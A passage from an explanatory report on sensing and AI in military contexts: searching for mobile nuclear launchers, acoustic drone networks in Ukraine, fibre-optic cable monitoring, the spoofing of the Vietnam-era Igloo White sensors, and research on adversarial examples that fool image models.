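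Long and Green emphasize the weight of mobile launchers. The Soviet SS-25, a truck-mounted missile deployed in 1985, weighed more than 100 tons with its launcher, and China's DF-31A is about as heavy. Only certain roads can carry such vehicles. A launcher also usually travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, which gives a searcher more to find. An attacker who knows that a parked launcher will stay in place needs only one warhead to destroy it.

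### Why 95 per cent does not disarm

If the attacker overcame all these difficulties and had a 0.95 probability of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, five would survive on average. The chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
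| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 200 | 95% | 10 | 0.004% |

The 95 per cent success rate has to apply to the whole process of finding, recognising, tracking and hitting a launcher. If the attacker finds 95 per cent of launchers and hits 95 per cent of those it finds, about ten in every 100 survive.

Missile defences might stop some of the missiles fired by surviving launchers. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the defences stop 80 per cent of them, the chance that none gets through is about 37 per cent, and only an attacker who wanted the war very badly would accept those odds.

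The risk to an attacker depends heavily on whether each launcher's chance of being detected is independent of the others'. If a detection method had a 95 per cent chance of finding all 100 launchers and a 5 per cent chance of finding none, perhaps because the owner had learned to fool it, five would still survive on average. But a reckless government might be tempted by the 95 per cent chance of complete success. It could not easily check that figure, because the owner would keep any trick that worked secret.

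### The Scud hunt and the Cold War

During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile launchers for Scuds, the ballistic missiles Iraq was firing at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The coalition could not confirm that it had destroyed a single launcher. Sceptics have cited this failure ever since as evidence that mobile missiles are safe from attack.

Long and Green call the hunt for Iraqi Scuds a misleading analogy for finding nuclear missile launchers. American intelligence had hardly studied the Scud force before the Gulf War and did not know its launch sites and hiding places. Iraqi crews received orders by landline or courier, so there were few radio signals to intercept. A Scud launcher weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, which makes it easier to hide. Coalition aircraft also carried conventional weapons, which need a much more exact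 target position than a nuclear warhead does, and their pilots had less reason to take risks than if the missiles had been aimed at American cities.

These are good reasons not to treat 1991 as a forecast. The point about radio is the weakest, because another country can avoid using it, as the Iraqis did. Long and Green reply that landlines and couriers are slow, tie launchers to fixed meeting points and may not survive a nuclear attack. That is true, but a government that fears for its launchers may accept all of those drawbacks.

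Long and Green's evidence that the United States could do better comes mainly from the Cold War. In July 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack Soviet mobile missiles. The goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force, according to a declassified National Security Agency history. Long and Green describe two efforts. One intercepted signals between launchers and their headquarters and had some success, according to press reports and the historian Matthew Aid. The other was a stealthy drone that would have watched the launchers continuously, but the government cancelled it when the Cold War ended.

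The record is suggestive but not conclusive, because censors blacked out the two pages of the agency's history that deal with mobile missiles. Even if the goal of 75 per cent were met, 25 launchers out of 100 would survive. Long and Green claim only that intelligence was much better than most experts thought, not that an attack would have succeeded. They point out that experts had been wrong before. In the 1950s, analysts at the research institute RAND assumed that America couldn't locate Soviet bases, while the Air Force was already targeting them using interviews with more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union. That precedent is of limited relevance to mobile launchers, however, because air bases stay in one place.

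### Iran in 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides newer evidence. Iran's missiles carry conventional warheads, and the attackers controlled the air and had weeks to search. By early April, American forces had struck more than 12,300 targets. Nearly half of Iran's launchers were still intact, according to intelligence obtained by CNN and summarised in Business Standard's *Iran has significant missile capability despite US-Israel strikes*, though the count may include some that bombing had buried. *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*, in The Spokesman-Review, cites Western officials who said that Iran had dispersed its launchers and kept moving them between sites.

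Estimates of Iran's launcher losses have varied widely. According to Mail.ru, Bloomberg reported in March that two Western assessments put the share destroyed at 60 per cent. But Report's *Iran still able to access around 70% of its pre-war missile stocks* (2026), which draws on the New York Times, says that Iran could use about half of its launchers when a ceasefire began on 8 April, and about 60 per cent after it had dug out another 100. Some of the launchers counted as destroyed in March may have only been trapped.

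The American government rejected the gloomier accounts, and its officials pointed out that Iranian missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent, according to WTOP News' *Inteligencia de EE.UU. evalúa que Irán mantiene una importante capacidad de lanzamiento* (2026). But that figure measures how much Iran was firing, not how much it had left. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested to Bloomberg that Iran might be saving its launchers. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports that American agencies were unsure how many of the launchers they had destroyed were dummies, and couldn't tell how many had been inside the bunkers they bombed.

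Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that by November American intelligence estimated Iran's remaining stock at between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, an assessment officials said they had low confidence in. The estimate is for missiles, which are easier to hide than launchers, but the range is still wide for a country that the world's best-equipped intelligence services had watched through months of war.

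Most of these figures come from anonymous officials at second or third hand, and none of the reports separates what radar satellites or AI contributed from what drones, spies and intercepted signals did. The figures are good enough to show that a large share of the launchers survived, but less useful for predicting how a nuclear attack would turn out. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher whose location is known only roughly, and a launcher trapped in a tunnel for a day can't retaliate promptly. However, an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have perhaps an hour, rather than five weeks, before the surviving launchers fired.

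### The dispute over counterforce

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that deterrence has long depended on arsenals being impossible to destroy in a first strike, and that technology is now undermining this condition. In a summary for the American Physical Society, Lieber explains that countries have protected their weapons by hardening them, for example in reinforced silos, or by concealing them. More accurate weapons have made hardening less effective, and better remote sensing has done the same to concealment. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

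Long and Green support them on mobile missiles, but rely less on radar satellites than on a combination of sources. These include stealthy drones such as the RQ-170, systems that locate a transmitter by comparing signals received on the ground, in the air and in space, and sensors small enough to disguise as rocks. The Chinese analyst Li Bin judged American efforts to track China's launchers from space uncertain at best. Long and Green criticise him for considering only space-based radar, but they do not dispute his analysis of it. Drones are difficult to use because they have to get into the country and stay there. An RQ-170 crashed in Iran in 2011, and Long and Green concede that the drone might not get through the dense air defences near China's coast.

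Critics mostly doubt that all this can work together in time. James Acton, whom Long and Green quote, calls it "fiendishly difficult" to find mobile missiles that a well-prepared enemy has hidden. In an Inside Science article, Jeffrey Lewis asks whether anyone can combine so much data very reliably and get it to the people who need it soon enough to act. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accept that machine learning could in principle help locate launchers, but warn that a disarming strike needs the information in real time. A footnote in FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) adds that mobile missiles and the methods of hunting them evolve together, so a forecast that assumes only the hunting methods improve will overstate the danger.

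Much of the disagreement depends on which country is under attack. Lieber and Press could well be right about a state with ten launchers, few roads and weak air defences. For Russia or China, calculations of how many launchers would survive support the critics, and both countries also have missiles in silos and submarines. Long and Green themselves stress that intelligence which could not have limited Soviet retaliation might be enough against a smaller arsenal.

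### Believing that the launchers are exposed

Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued in a 2018 RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, that the effect of AI on nuclear strategy depends as much on what rivals believe it can do as on what it can do. A government whose advisers expect only one of its 100 launchers to survive an attack faces the "use it or lose it" dilemma even if 50 would survive. Horowitz and colleagues likewise think AI is more likely to be perceived as enabling counterforce than to actually enable it.

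The attacker can also be wrong. If it thinks it has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher when the true figure is 95 per cent, it will expect a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all but have only a 0.6 per cent chance. Exercises might not reveal the mistake, because an attacker with a true rate of 95 per cent will still destroy 20 practice launchers out of 20 more than a third of the time.

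It is difficult for a country searching for a rival's missiles to reassure the rival, because the rival can see part of the search. Long and Green imagine the rival's leaders asking why the country would spend so much on finding their missiles if it thought a first strike irrational. The country could answer that it wants to find conventional missiles, which may be true, but the same satellites and models also find nuclear ones.

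### What the owner can do

The simplest response is to build more launchers. Doubling the force from 100 to 200 doubles the average number of survivors, but it is very expensive and may persuade the rival to buy more satellites and warheads. China has also built new missile silos, which *Counterforce Dilemmas and the Risk of Nuclear War in East Asia* (Bowers, 2022) discusses alongside the arms competition between the two Koreas. A silo can't move, but an attacker who doesn't know which silos are empty has to aim at all of them.

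Dispersal makes the search harder. If the launchers spread out over ten times as many tiles, the model in the earlier example produces about 10,000 false reports for the same 95 true ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its reports are real. Launchers that stay in their garrisons in peacetime don't have this protection, and a surprise attack can catch them there. But sending them out in a crisis can alarm a rival, as sending submarines to sea can. Long and Green warn that signs of dispersal could strengthen the case for a first strike while some launchers are still within reach.

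Decoys are cheaper than launchers. If the owner of 100 launchers adds 900 decoys that look the same to an attacker with 500 warheads, the attacker can aim at only half of the 1,000 objects. Even if each warhead works 95 per cent of the time, about 52 launchers survive. The benefit shrinks quickly if the decoys never move, need fuel or have guards.

The last option is launch on warning, which means firing the missiles after detecting an attack but before it arrives. The attacker's satellites then matter much less, because the launchers they found may be empty by the time the warheads land. But the owner has to decide within minutes, and a false warning could start the war that the missiles were supposed to prevent. Horowitz and colleagues expect that the governments most worried about their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to automate parts of this process, despite the risk of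 error. A government that fears its enemy's detection software could therefore come to trust its own warning software too much.

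## Listening networks for defence

A defender guarding a city or a cable can install sensors in advance and only has to notice something approaching, whereas an attacker hunting mobile launchers must find nearly all of them, in another country, before they move. Ukraine tracks low-flying drones with thousands of cheap microphones, and countries around the Baltic and North Seas are testing seabed cables that can detect ships and dragging anchors. Both kinds of network suit defence better than attack, though neither can stop a threat by itself.

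### Why Ukraine listens for drones

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides distant objects that fly low. Over flat ground, the greatest distance in kilometres at which a radar can detect a target is about

d = 4.1(√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in metres. A radar on a 10-metre mast can detect a drone flying at 2,000 metres from up to 196 kilometres away, but a drone at 50 metres from only up to 42 kilometres away. Hills and trees shorten this range further, and small drones return weak echoes.

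Anyone nearby can hear a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia also builds as the Geran. But Ukraine could not post listeners all over the country day and night, so two Ukrainian engineers put a microphone and a mobile phone on a six-foot pole. Defense One's *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024) quotes General James Hecker, then the commander of US air forces in Europe, as saying that Ukraine had about 9,500 of these sensors, at $400 to $500 each. The whole network, called Sky Fortress, therefore cost less than $5 million.

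The Sky Fortress network has since grown. *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (2026) gives an unconfirmed figure of 14,000 to 15,000 sensors, each costing less than $1,000. Newer sensors have a dedicated processor and a small dish that concentrates the sound, like the acoustic mirrors that armies used before radar. In UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress*, an engineer at the company said NATO had promised to fund 15,000 more.

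### From engine noise to a track

Each station first has to determine whether a sound comes from a drone. Propellers and piston engines produce regular tones. A two-bladed propeller that turns 100 times a second, for example, produces a tone at 200 hertz and others at 400, 600 and so on. Software measures the strength of the sound at each frequency, and a trained model classifies the pattern. Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinská obrana drony také poslouchá. Zvook hledá jejich zvukovou stopu pomocí mikrofonů* describes this process in Zvook, a smaller network with the same origins as Sky Fortress. Its developers used hundreds of thousands of recordings to train the model to distinguish Shaheds and cruise missiles from traffic, wind, barking dogs and farm machinery.

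Vehicles are probably the hardest to rule out, since their engines also produce evenly spaced low tones. *EchoHawk* (2026), a study of drone detection, therefore uses simulated vehicles with overlapping tones. It also warns against using clips from one recording session in both the training and the test data, because a model can then score well through shortcuts such as recognising one microphone's hum.

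The network then works out where the drone is. If one microphone picks up a sound two seconds before another, the drone is about 680 metres closer to the first, because sound travels at roughly 340 metres a second. In general,

d_B − d_A = c(t_B − t_A)

where d_A and d_B are the distances from the drone to the two microphones, t_A and t_B are the arrival times, and c is the speed of sound. All the points that satisfy this equation lie on a curve. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the drone is where the two cross. A fourth can help to give its height. Repeating the calculation as the drone flies on gives its speed and direction.

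Weather limits the accuracy. A wind of 10 metres a second changes the arrival time of a sound from 5 kilometres away by about 0.4 seconds, which causes an error of about 140 metres. The sound also takes nearly 15 seconds to arrive, and in that time a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour moves more than 700 metres. Software can correct for this delay once it has a track.

Stations can also measure the direction of a sound and combine their bearings. Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense* says that Zvook can detect a drone from about 5 kilometres away and report it within 12 seconds. Its developers were working on a set of four microphones accurate to about 5 degrees, which is an error of about 440 metres at that distance. If Sky Fortress has a similar range and its 14,000 sensors were evenly spaced, an average point in Ukraine would be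 within range of just under two of them. That is too few to locate a drone from the sound's arrival times, so the sensors are more useful if Ukraine concentrates them along likely routes.

Requiring several stations to agree also reduces false alarms. If each of 14,000 stations wrongly reports a drone in 1 per cent of minutes, the network produces 140 false reports a minute, far too many to act on. If the network instead forms about 14,000 groups of three neighbours and requires all three to report in the same minute, it gets only about 20 false alarms a day, provided the errors are independent, which they would not be in a thunderstorm. The rule also causes some misses. If each station detects a passing drone 80 per cent of the time, a group of three detects it only 51 per cent of the time. But a drone that flies past five separate groups has only a 3 per cent chance of escaping them all.

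### Eighty drones out of 84

Hecker also reported the best-known result, saying in July 2024 that Sky Fortress had helped Ukrainian troops shoot down 80 of the 84 drones Russia sent in one raid about three months earlier. The network sends each drone's route to tablets carried by mobile gun teams, and Hecker said a gunner needed only six hours of training.

This interception rate is impressive, but it does not measure how well the microphones work. Other sensors may have found some of the 80 drones, and the microphones may have detected the four that got through. The rate also comes from a single raid, described by a general who was urging NATO to buy cheaper equipment. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a note from the NATO body that coordinates aid to Ukraine, repeats the figure, but it relies on press reports and was prepared with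 the help of AI. It also gives Ukraine 14,000 sensors but then says the network must expand to 12,500.

Estimates of the share of drones detected differ widely. Riki Ellison, founder of an American group that campaigns for missile defence, told The Economist that Sky Fortress detects most of the attack drones that Russia uses against Ukraine. The Russian pro-military site Topwar cites a Ukrainian claim that acoustic sensors find 20 per cent of air targets. The two estimates may cover different targets, since "air targets" could include high-flying missiles. Neither includes a false-alarm rate.

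### How an attacker can adapt

Online.ua's *Ukraine has adopted a new strategy to protect the sky* reports that Russian forces have begun to muffle or otherwise alter the sound of their drones, and that the detection algorithms are adapting quickly. Rapid adaptation is plausible because Ukraine can record the new sound during one raid and retrain the model before the next.

A new engine can cause more trouble by making the drone faster, because defenders then get less warning. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* describes a gun turret that Ukraine uses against jet-powered drones. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 100 seconds to cover the last 5 kilometres to a listening station. The sound takes 15 seconds to arrive and the report takes another 12, which leaves people at the station 73 seconds of warning.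 If the drone flies twice as fast, they have 23. A gun team 50 kilometres further along the route still gets about eight minutes, which is why a network is much more useful than a single microphone.

Flying higher also weakens the network. If a station's range is 5 kilometres, it can detect a drone at 3,000 metres only within 4 kilometres horizontally, so it covers 36 per cent less ground. At that height, most machine guns cannot reach the drone, but radar can detect it from much further away. An attacker can instead send drones over the sea or through gaps between stations. Such routes may be longer, and Ukraine can fill any gap it finds for a few hundred dollars.

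### How a fibre becomes a sensor

Distributed acoustic sensing, or DAS, uses an optical fibre like those that carry internet traffic. An instrument at one end sends laser pulses into the fibre. Tiny irregularities in the glass scatter a little of the light back, an effect called Rayleigh backscatter. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so light that returns after a tenth of a millisecond has travelled 10 kilometres along the fibre and back.

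Vibrations in the seabed stretch and squeeze the fibre, which changes the phase of the returning light. The instrument compares the phase at the two ends of a short section, called the gauge length:

Δφ = 4πnξLε/λ

Here Δφ is the change in phase, L is the gauge length, and ε is the strain (the fraction by which that section stretches). λ is the laser's wavelength, n describes how much the glass slows light, and ξ corrects for the effect of stretching on the glass. With common values and a gauge length of 10 metres, a stretch of a ten-thousandth of a millimetre changes the phase by about a sixth of a cycle.

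The instrument normally waits for light to return from the far end before it sends another pulse. This allows about 3,600 pulses a second in a 28-kilometre cable, but only 1,000 in a 100-kilometre one. The gauge length also limits what the system can detect, because a sound wave shorter than twice that length partly cancels itself out. For one North Sea cable with a 10-metre gauge length, the limit was about 88 hertz, which is high enough to detect the low rumble of a ship.

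Commercial DAS systems typically work over a few tens of kilometres, and special pulses can extend this beyond 100. On long internet cables, Libertad Digital's *Europa prepara cables submarinos espía para blindar infraestructuras críticas* (2026) puts the usual limit at the first repeater, which boosts the signal and sits some 60 to 100 kilometres from the instrument. DAS is therefore much better suited to coasts and narrow seas than to the open ocean.

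### Ships, anchors and storms

Unlike the engine of a Shahed, these strains are beyond human senses, and there are too many measurements for people to examine. A model has to recognise a dragging anchor among passing ships, trawlers, waves and earthquakes. Waves mostly produce slow changes, which engineers can filter out, although a storm can still shake a cable hard. A trial report filed with Norway's fisheries directorate, Fiskeridirektoratet, found that the waves of one storm in August 2025 affected the cable most between 5 and 15 kilometres offshore. Timing helps distinguish earthquakes from ships, because an earthquake shakes many kilometres of cable within seconds, while a ship's signal moves along the cable at the speed of the ship. Trawlers are probably harder to tell from anchors because they also drag heavy equipment across the seabed.

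Ramirez-Torres, Macias-Guarasa and colleagues (2025), in *Vessel Detection and Localization Using Distributed Acoustic Sensing*, attempted the simpler task of detecting ships. They recorded ten days of vibrations from a 28-kilometre cable off Zeebrugge, Belgium, and used a stretch of about 2.5 kilometres that crosses a shipping lane. They took their labels from AIS, the system most large ships use to broadcast their position by radio. They then used a model to detect whether any ship was within 1,000 metres.

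The detector identified 80 per cent of the cases in which a ship was nearby and gave a false alarm in about 5 per cent of the others. About 89 per cent of its reports were correct, partly because the lane is busy, with a ship nearby about 30 per cent of the time. On a quiet cable with a ship nearby 1 per cent of the time, only about one in seven of its reports would be correct.

The labels also omit ships that have switched off their AIS, which are the ones a coastguard most wants to find. If the model correctly detects one, the researchers count a false alarm. There were probably few such ships in a busy Belgian shipping lane, but nobody can tell from these data how well the model detects them.

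For ships within 1,000 metres, the best version of the model estimated the distance to the cable with an average error of 141 metres. In a comparison that used less data for each estimate, a learned model was off by 171 metres, while a conventional method based on arrival times was off by 225 metres. The conventional method needs no training data, which matters because Ramirez-Torres and colleagues tested their model on only one cable. *A Distributed Acoustic Sensing Dataset for Vessel Detection and Localization* (2026), by the same team, lists eight earlier public datasets from seabed cables, only one of which has labels for detecting ships.

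### Trials in the Baltic

Recordings of sabotage are rare, so researchers simulate it. SLDinfo's *Protecting undersea Infrastructure in the Baltic Sea* (2026) describes a trial off the Swedish island of Gotland in which scientists from a NATO research centre dropped anchors to reproduce the sound.

In April 2026, naval teams played the attackers in an exercise near Rostock, Germany, for which the manufacturer Alcatel Submarine Networks supplied a distributed acoustic sensing (DAS) system. The company says that the system distinguished ordinary traffic, dragging anchors, trawling and deliberate interference "with high confidence", and that a network including it missed none of the simulated intrusions around an offshore platform. The company does not say how many intrusions or false alarms there were. If there were ten intrusions, a detector that misses a quarter of intrusions on average would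 still have about a 6 per cent chance of detecting them all.

Finland tested DAS in the Gulf of Finland in June. *Finland tests acoustic monitoring for CUI protection* (Pagni, 2026) reports that the border guard and navy used a ship and a remote-controlled underwater robot. The telecoms company Elisa, whose cable served as the sensor, says the partners successfully simulated threats such as a dragging anchor, and that it is building a service to alert the authorities automatically. Elisa gives no error rates. The European Defence Agency also planned an industrial demonstration for November.

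### Why these networks suit defenders

Ukraine chooses where to put its microphones and can record months of ordinary noise at each one. A cable owner knows where every metre of its fibre lies. Neither has to place or hide sensors in enemy territory, as a state hunting a rival's launchers often must.

Ukraine's listening network and the owners of undersea cables both get plenty of data, but Ukraine's data are better. Russian raids supply new recordings of real attacks, and by morning Ukraine often knows from wreckage and damage which reports were true. Cable owners get similar feedback about ships but hardly any about saboteurs. A navy looking for a rival's missile submarines has neither plentiful data nor this kind of feedback.

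A false alarm usually just sends a gun team on a wasted drive or uses some of a patrol boat's fuel. The defender can therefore set a low detection threshold and catch more real targets.

These advantages may not transfer to another country. Lithuania announced in October 2026 that it was introducing Sky Fortress, and TV3.lt's *Ministerija* reports that the defence ministry will test how well it recognises drones under local conditions. Hostile drones are much rarer there than in Ukraine, so a larger share of the system's reports will probably be false. Lithuania also sent drone alerts to residents of several regions that month. People may stop going to shelters if false alarms often send them there.

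### The same sensors in attack

Armies can use microphones to find targets as well as to defend themselves. NSATU says that Ukrainian acoustic systems can locate artillery up to 25 kilometres away, and that one or two people can carry a set of five sensors, which weighs about 25 kilograms. An advancing army could use them too, just as American forces dropped sensors along trails in Laos to find trucks to bomb. But sound takes 74 seconds to travel 25 kilometres, so a gun crew at that distance that fires and leaves within a minute will be gone before the sound reaches the sensors.

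Fibre-optic sensors can also detect submarines. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24 reports on OptiArray, a fibre-optic cable with underwater microphones that is towed by a ship. The Dutch military says it can detect targets more than 100 kilometres away, although the range depends on how loud the target is. The manufacturer suggests that civilian ships could carry it, and the same technology can protect seabed cables.

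The engineer David Stupples suggests in Asia Times that a single transoceanic cable could become an enormous underwater microphone. Repeaters prevent this with current distributed acoustic sensing (DAS). New cables could carry separate sensors every 20 or 30 kilometres, but owners can't easily add them to existing cables. Experts cited by Libertad Digital say nobody has yet shown that such systems can reliably locate nuclear submarines. A country might still use coastal cables to detect a rival's submarines passing through a strait, which would give an advantage to whichever country controls the coast, even if it is planning an attack.

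### Detection without a response

Sky Fortress is useful because somebody can shoot at the drones it finds, so adding microphones would not help with a munitions shortage. Hecker said that a couple of months earlier he had been "a little bit nervous" because Ukraine was running short of some munitions.

At sea, the time to respond may be short. Ramirez-Torres and colleagues chose their 1,000-metre threshold partly because a Spanish monitoring company starts watching ships more closely at that distance. A ship at 10 knots covers 1,000 metres in a little over three minutes, and the selected model uses 90 seconds of data to decide. No patrol boat is likely to arrive in the time left, though a radio call might persuade an innocent captain to raise the anchor.

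A warning may be more useful for saving the next cable than the one already damaged. *Cutting the Cord* (Kravets, 2026) reports that on Christmas Day 2024 the tanker *Eagle S* allegedly dragged its anchor for about 60 miles across the Gulf of Finland and cut five cables. Even at 10 knots that would take about five hours, long enough for the authorities to intervene if they knew at the start. Finland moved faster a year later. *Finland seizes vessel suspected of damaging undersea cable* (Oelofse, 2025) reports that police seized the cargo ship *Fitburg* on the same day Elisa detected a fault. The cable was already damaged, but Elisa says the quick response protected others.

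Better detection would probably not have changed what happened to the crew of the *Eagle S*. A Helsinki court dismissed the case against the captain because it lacked jurisdiction under the law of the sea. A recording of the anchor would have helped prove what the ship did, but it would not have given the court the power to try him.

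## Deceiving machine perception

An opponent who knows that a machine is watching can feed it false evidence. Armies have long used decoys, but when a machine relies on cues that people cannot perceive, an opponent may be able to alter those cues without anyone noticing. American forces in Laos had trouble even with simple sensors that measured sound and vibration. Experiments on image models since 2019 show that learned detectors can be deceived in much subtler ways. Strategists disagree about whether AI will, on balance, help those who hide or those who search.

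### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam sent trucks south through the jungles of Laos along a network of roads called the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Laos was neutral, and the United States could not send large numbers of ground troops there, so its Air Force listened for the trucks with sensors dropped from aircraft. The system, Igloo White, began operating in late 1967, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. Other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the sensors' signals to a centre in Thailand for analysis.

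Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) reports that the network had about 20,000 sensors, most of which measured sound or ground vibration. The acoustic sensors, adapted from the buoys navies use to hunt submarines, hung in trees or stuck in the ground like darts. Another type, the "people sniffer", detected the chemicals in sweat and urine. Computers calculated a convoy's speed and direction from the signals. For example, if two sensors 500 metres apart responded two minutes apart, the trucks were travelling at 15 kilometres an hour. Aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes, but the sensors could not locate each truck exactly, so the pilots bombed the whole zone.

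Wind, thunder, rain and animals, especially frogs, also set off the vibration sensors. The North Vietnamese caused more false alarms by driving animals up the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees. In other stories, soldiers moved the sensors or drove trucks in circles around them, but the website The Ho Chi Minh Trail notes that nobody has verified these.

A bucket of urine gives off some of the same chemicals as a group of soldiers, so the sensor could measure those chemicals correctly and still produce a false report. Someone listening to a microphone might have heard mooing and realized that a reported convoy was cattle. In one recording, a North Vietnamese soldier orders another to climb a tree and fetch a sensor's parachute, because he wants his girlfriend to make a dress from it. The crews of the relay aircraft could listen, but the staff watching the screens in Thailand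 could not, and vibration sensors provided no sound.

### How the errors stayed hidden

The Air Force reported that it had destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after that. Senate staff pointed out in 1971 that the last figure was far more than the American embassy believed North Vietnam had. They wrote that most officials discounted the claims by about 30 per cent, which would reduce the 20,000 to about 14,000, while the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency took off 75 per cent, which would reduce it to 5,000.

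Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported. This makes the totals more plausible but does not show which sensor reports were false. The published figures also do not separate the trucks that sensors found from those that pilots found on their own.

Missed trucks were even harder to count, because a screen without alarms could mean either that no trucks were passing or that the sensors had missed them. The sensors covered only the roads that the Americans knew about, and North Vietnam added a mile or two of road every day. The tanks that reached South Vietnam in 1972 had travelled the whole trail undetected.

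The sensors did much better in early 1968 at Khe Sanh, a besieged American base in South Vietnam. The Marines, who had opposed the project, called them effective. Troops defending a base soon learn whether the enemy is where the sensors indicate, but nobody could easily check a bombed patch of Laotian jungle.

*The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, concludes that the bombing campaign did no more than inconvenience the enemy. Nalty blames the jungle, North Vietnamese resilience, the limits of the technology and poor knowledge of the trail, so spoofing was at most part of the problem. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) calls the sensor project "at best, mildly successful, and easily spoofed", but does not estimate how many reports were spoofed, an estimate that is probably impossible to make.

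### Pictures with the wrong labels

A person standing under the bucket would not have mistaken it for a soldier. Adversarial examples are harder to detect because they fool a model with changes that people cannot see. Many researchers used to regard them as flaws in the models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that models were relying on real patterns that people do not perceive.

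They define a feature f as any number that can be calculated from a picture x. Suppose the label y is +1 for one kind of object and −1 for another. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an opponent has made the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

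A useful but non-robust feature helps a model predict the correct label, but an adversary can make it misleading with small changes to the input. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that helps it predict the label, robust or not.

To find out whether such features exist, the team took a photograph of a dog, for example, and changed its pixels very slightly until an ordinary model classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, choosing the new labels at random, so a person looking at the pictures labelled "cat" would see a mix of dogs, ships and frogs. They then trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels.

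The new model was right 63.3 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, where guessing is right 10 per cent of the time. If the tiny changes had been meaningless quirks of the first model, the new one should have done no better than guessing.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet photographs |
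|---|---|---|
| Normal, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row, which uses the fixed rule, is the strictest test. Altering a picture of a dog so that the model classifies it as a cat might also add a faint visible trace of a cat, and the researcher Gabriel Goh found that such leaks could explain a little of the accuracy with random labels. The fixed rule might label every altered dog "cat", so a model that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The model trained on these pictures still got 43.7 per cent right, so the invisible patterns must carry information about what is in normal pictures.

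The result also helps explain why a change designed to fool one model often fools others. The team trained five other network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures also tended to be fooled most often by changes made for the original model. An opponent may therefore be able to deceive a detector he has never had access to, if he can train his own on similar data.

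### What later studies dispute

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that the invisible, non-robust patterns are useful only for some kinds of training. They tested these patterns on models that first learn from pictures without labels. On one set of photographs, a model that learned by matching altered copies of the same picture kept only 7.4 per cent of its usual accuracy with the non-robust patterns, but 77.5 per cent with the robust ones. A model trained on labels kept 64.5 and 88.0 per cent respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust patterns are more like shortcuts than real features.

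This narrows the original claim without refuting it. A shortcut can still predict the right answer on new pictures. For example, the way hospital staff take an X-ray can help a model predict the patient's race. Many military detectors also learn from labels, and the patterns do work in models trained that way.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns that fool machine perception are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, analysts might learn to look for some of them.

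Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different mechanism and note that researchers have not agreed on one. A network often represents more features than it has room to keep separate, which is called superposition. The features overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. Suppose 80 features each overlap with "launcher" by 0.1. If an opponent raises each of them by 0.1, each adds 0.01 to "launcher", for a total of 0.8, which may be enough to trigger a report.

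In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition, or overlap between features, made attacks easier, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when a network had enough room to keep its features apart. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether training against attacks reduced the signs of superposition, and it did. Superposition is therefore a plausible cause of adversarial examples, but it may not be the only one.

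### Why seeing more can mean being misled more

The same faint evidence can both inform a model and mislead it. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each on average 0.02 brighter if a launcher is present and 0.02 darker if not. Random noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 1, fifty times as large, so a person sees nothing. A model that adds up all the pixels gets a total of about +200 or −200, with a standard deviation of 100, and is right 97.7 per cent of the time.

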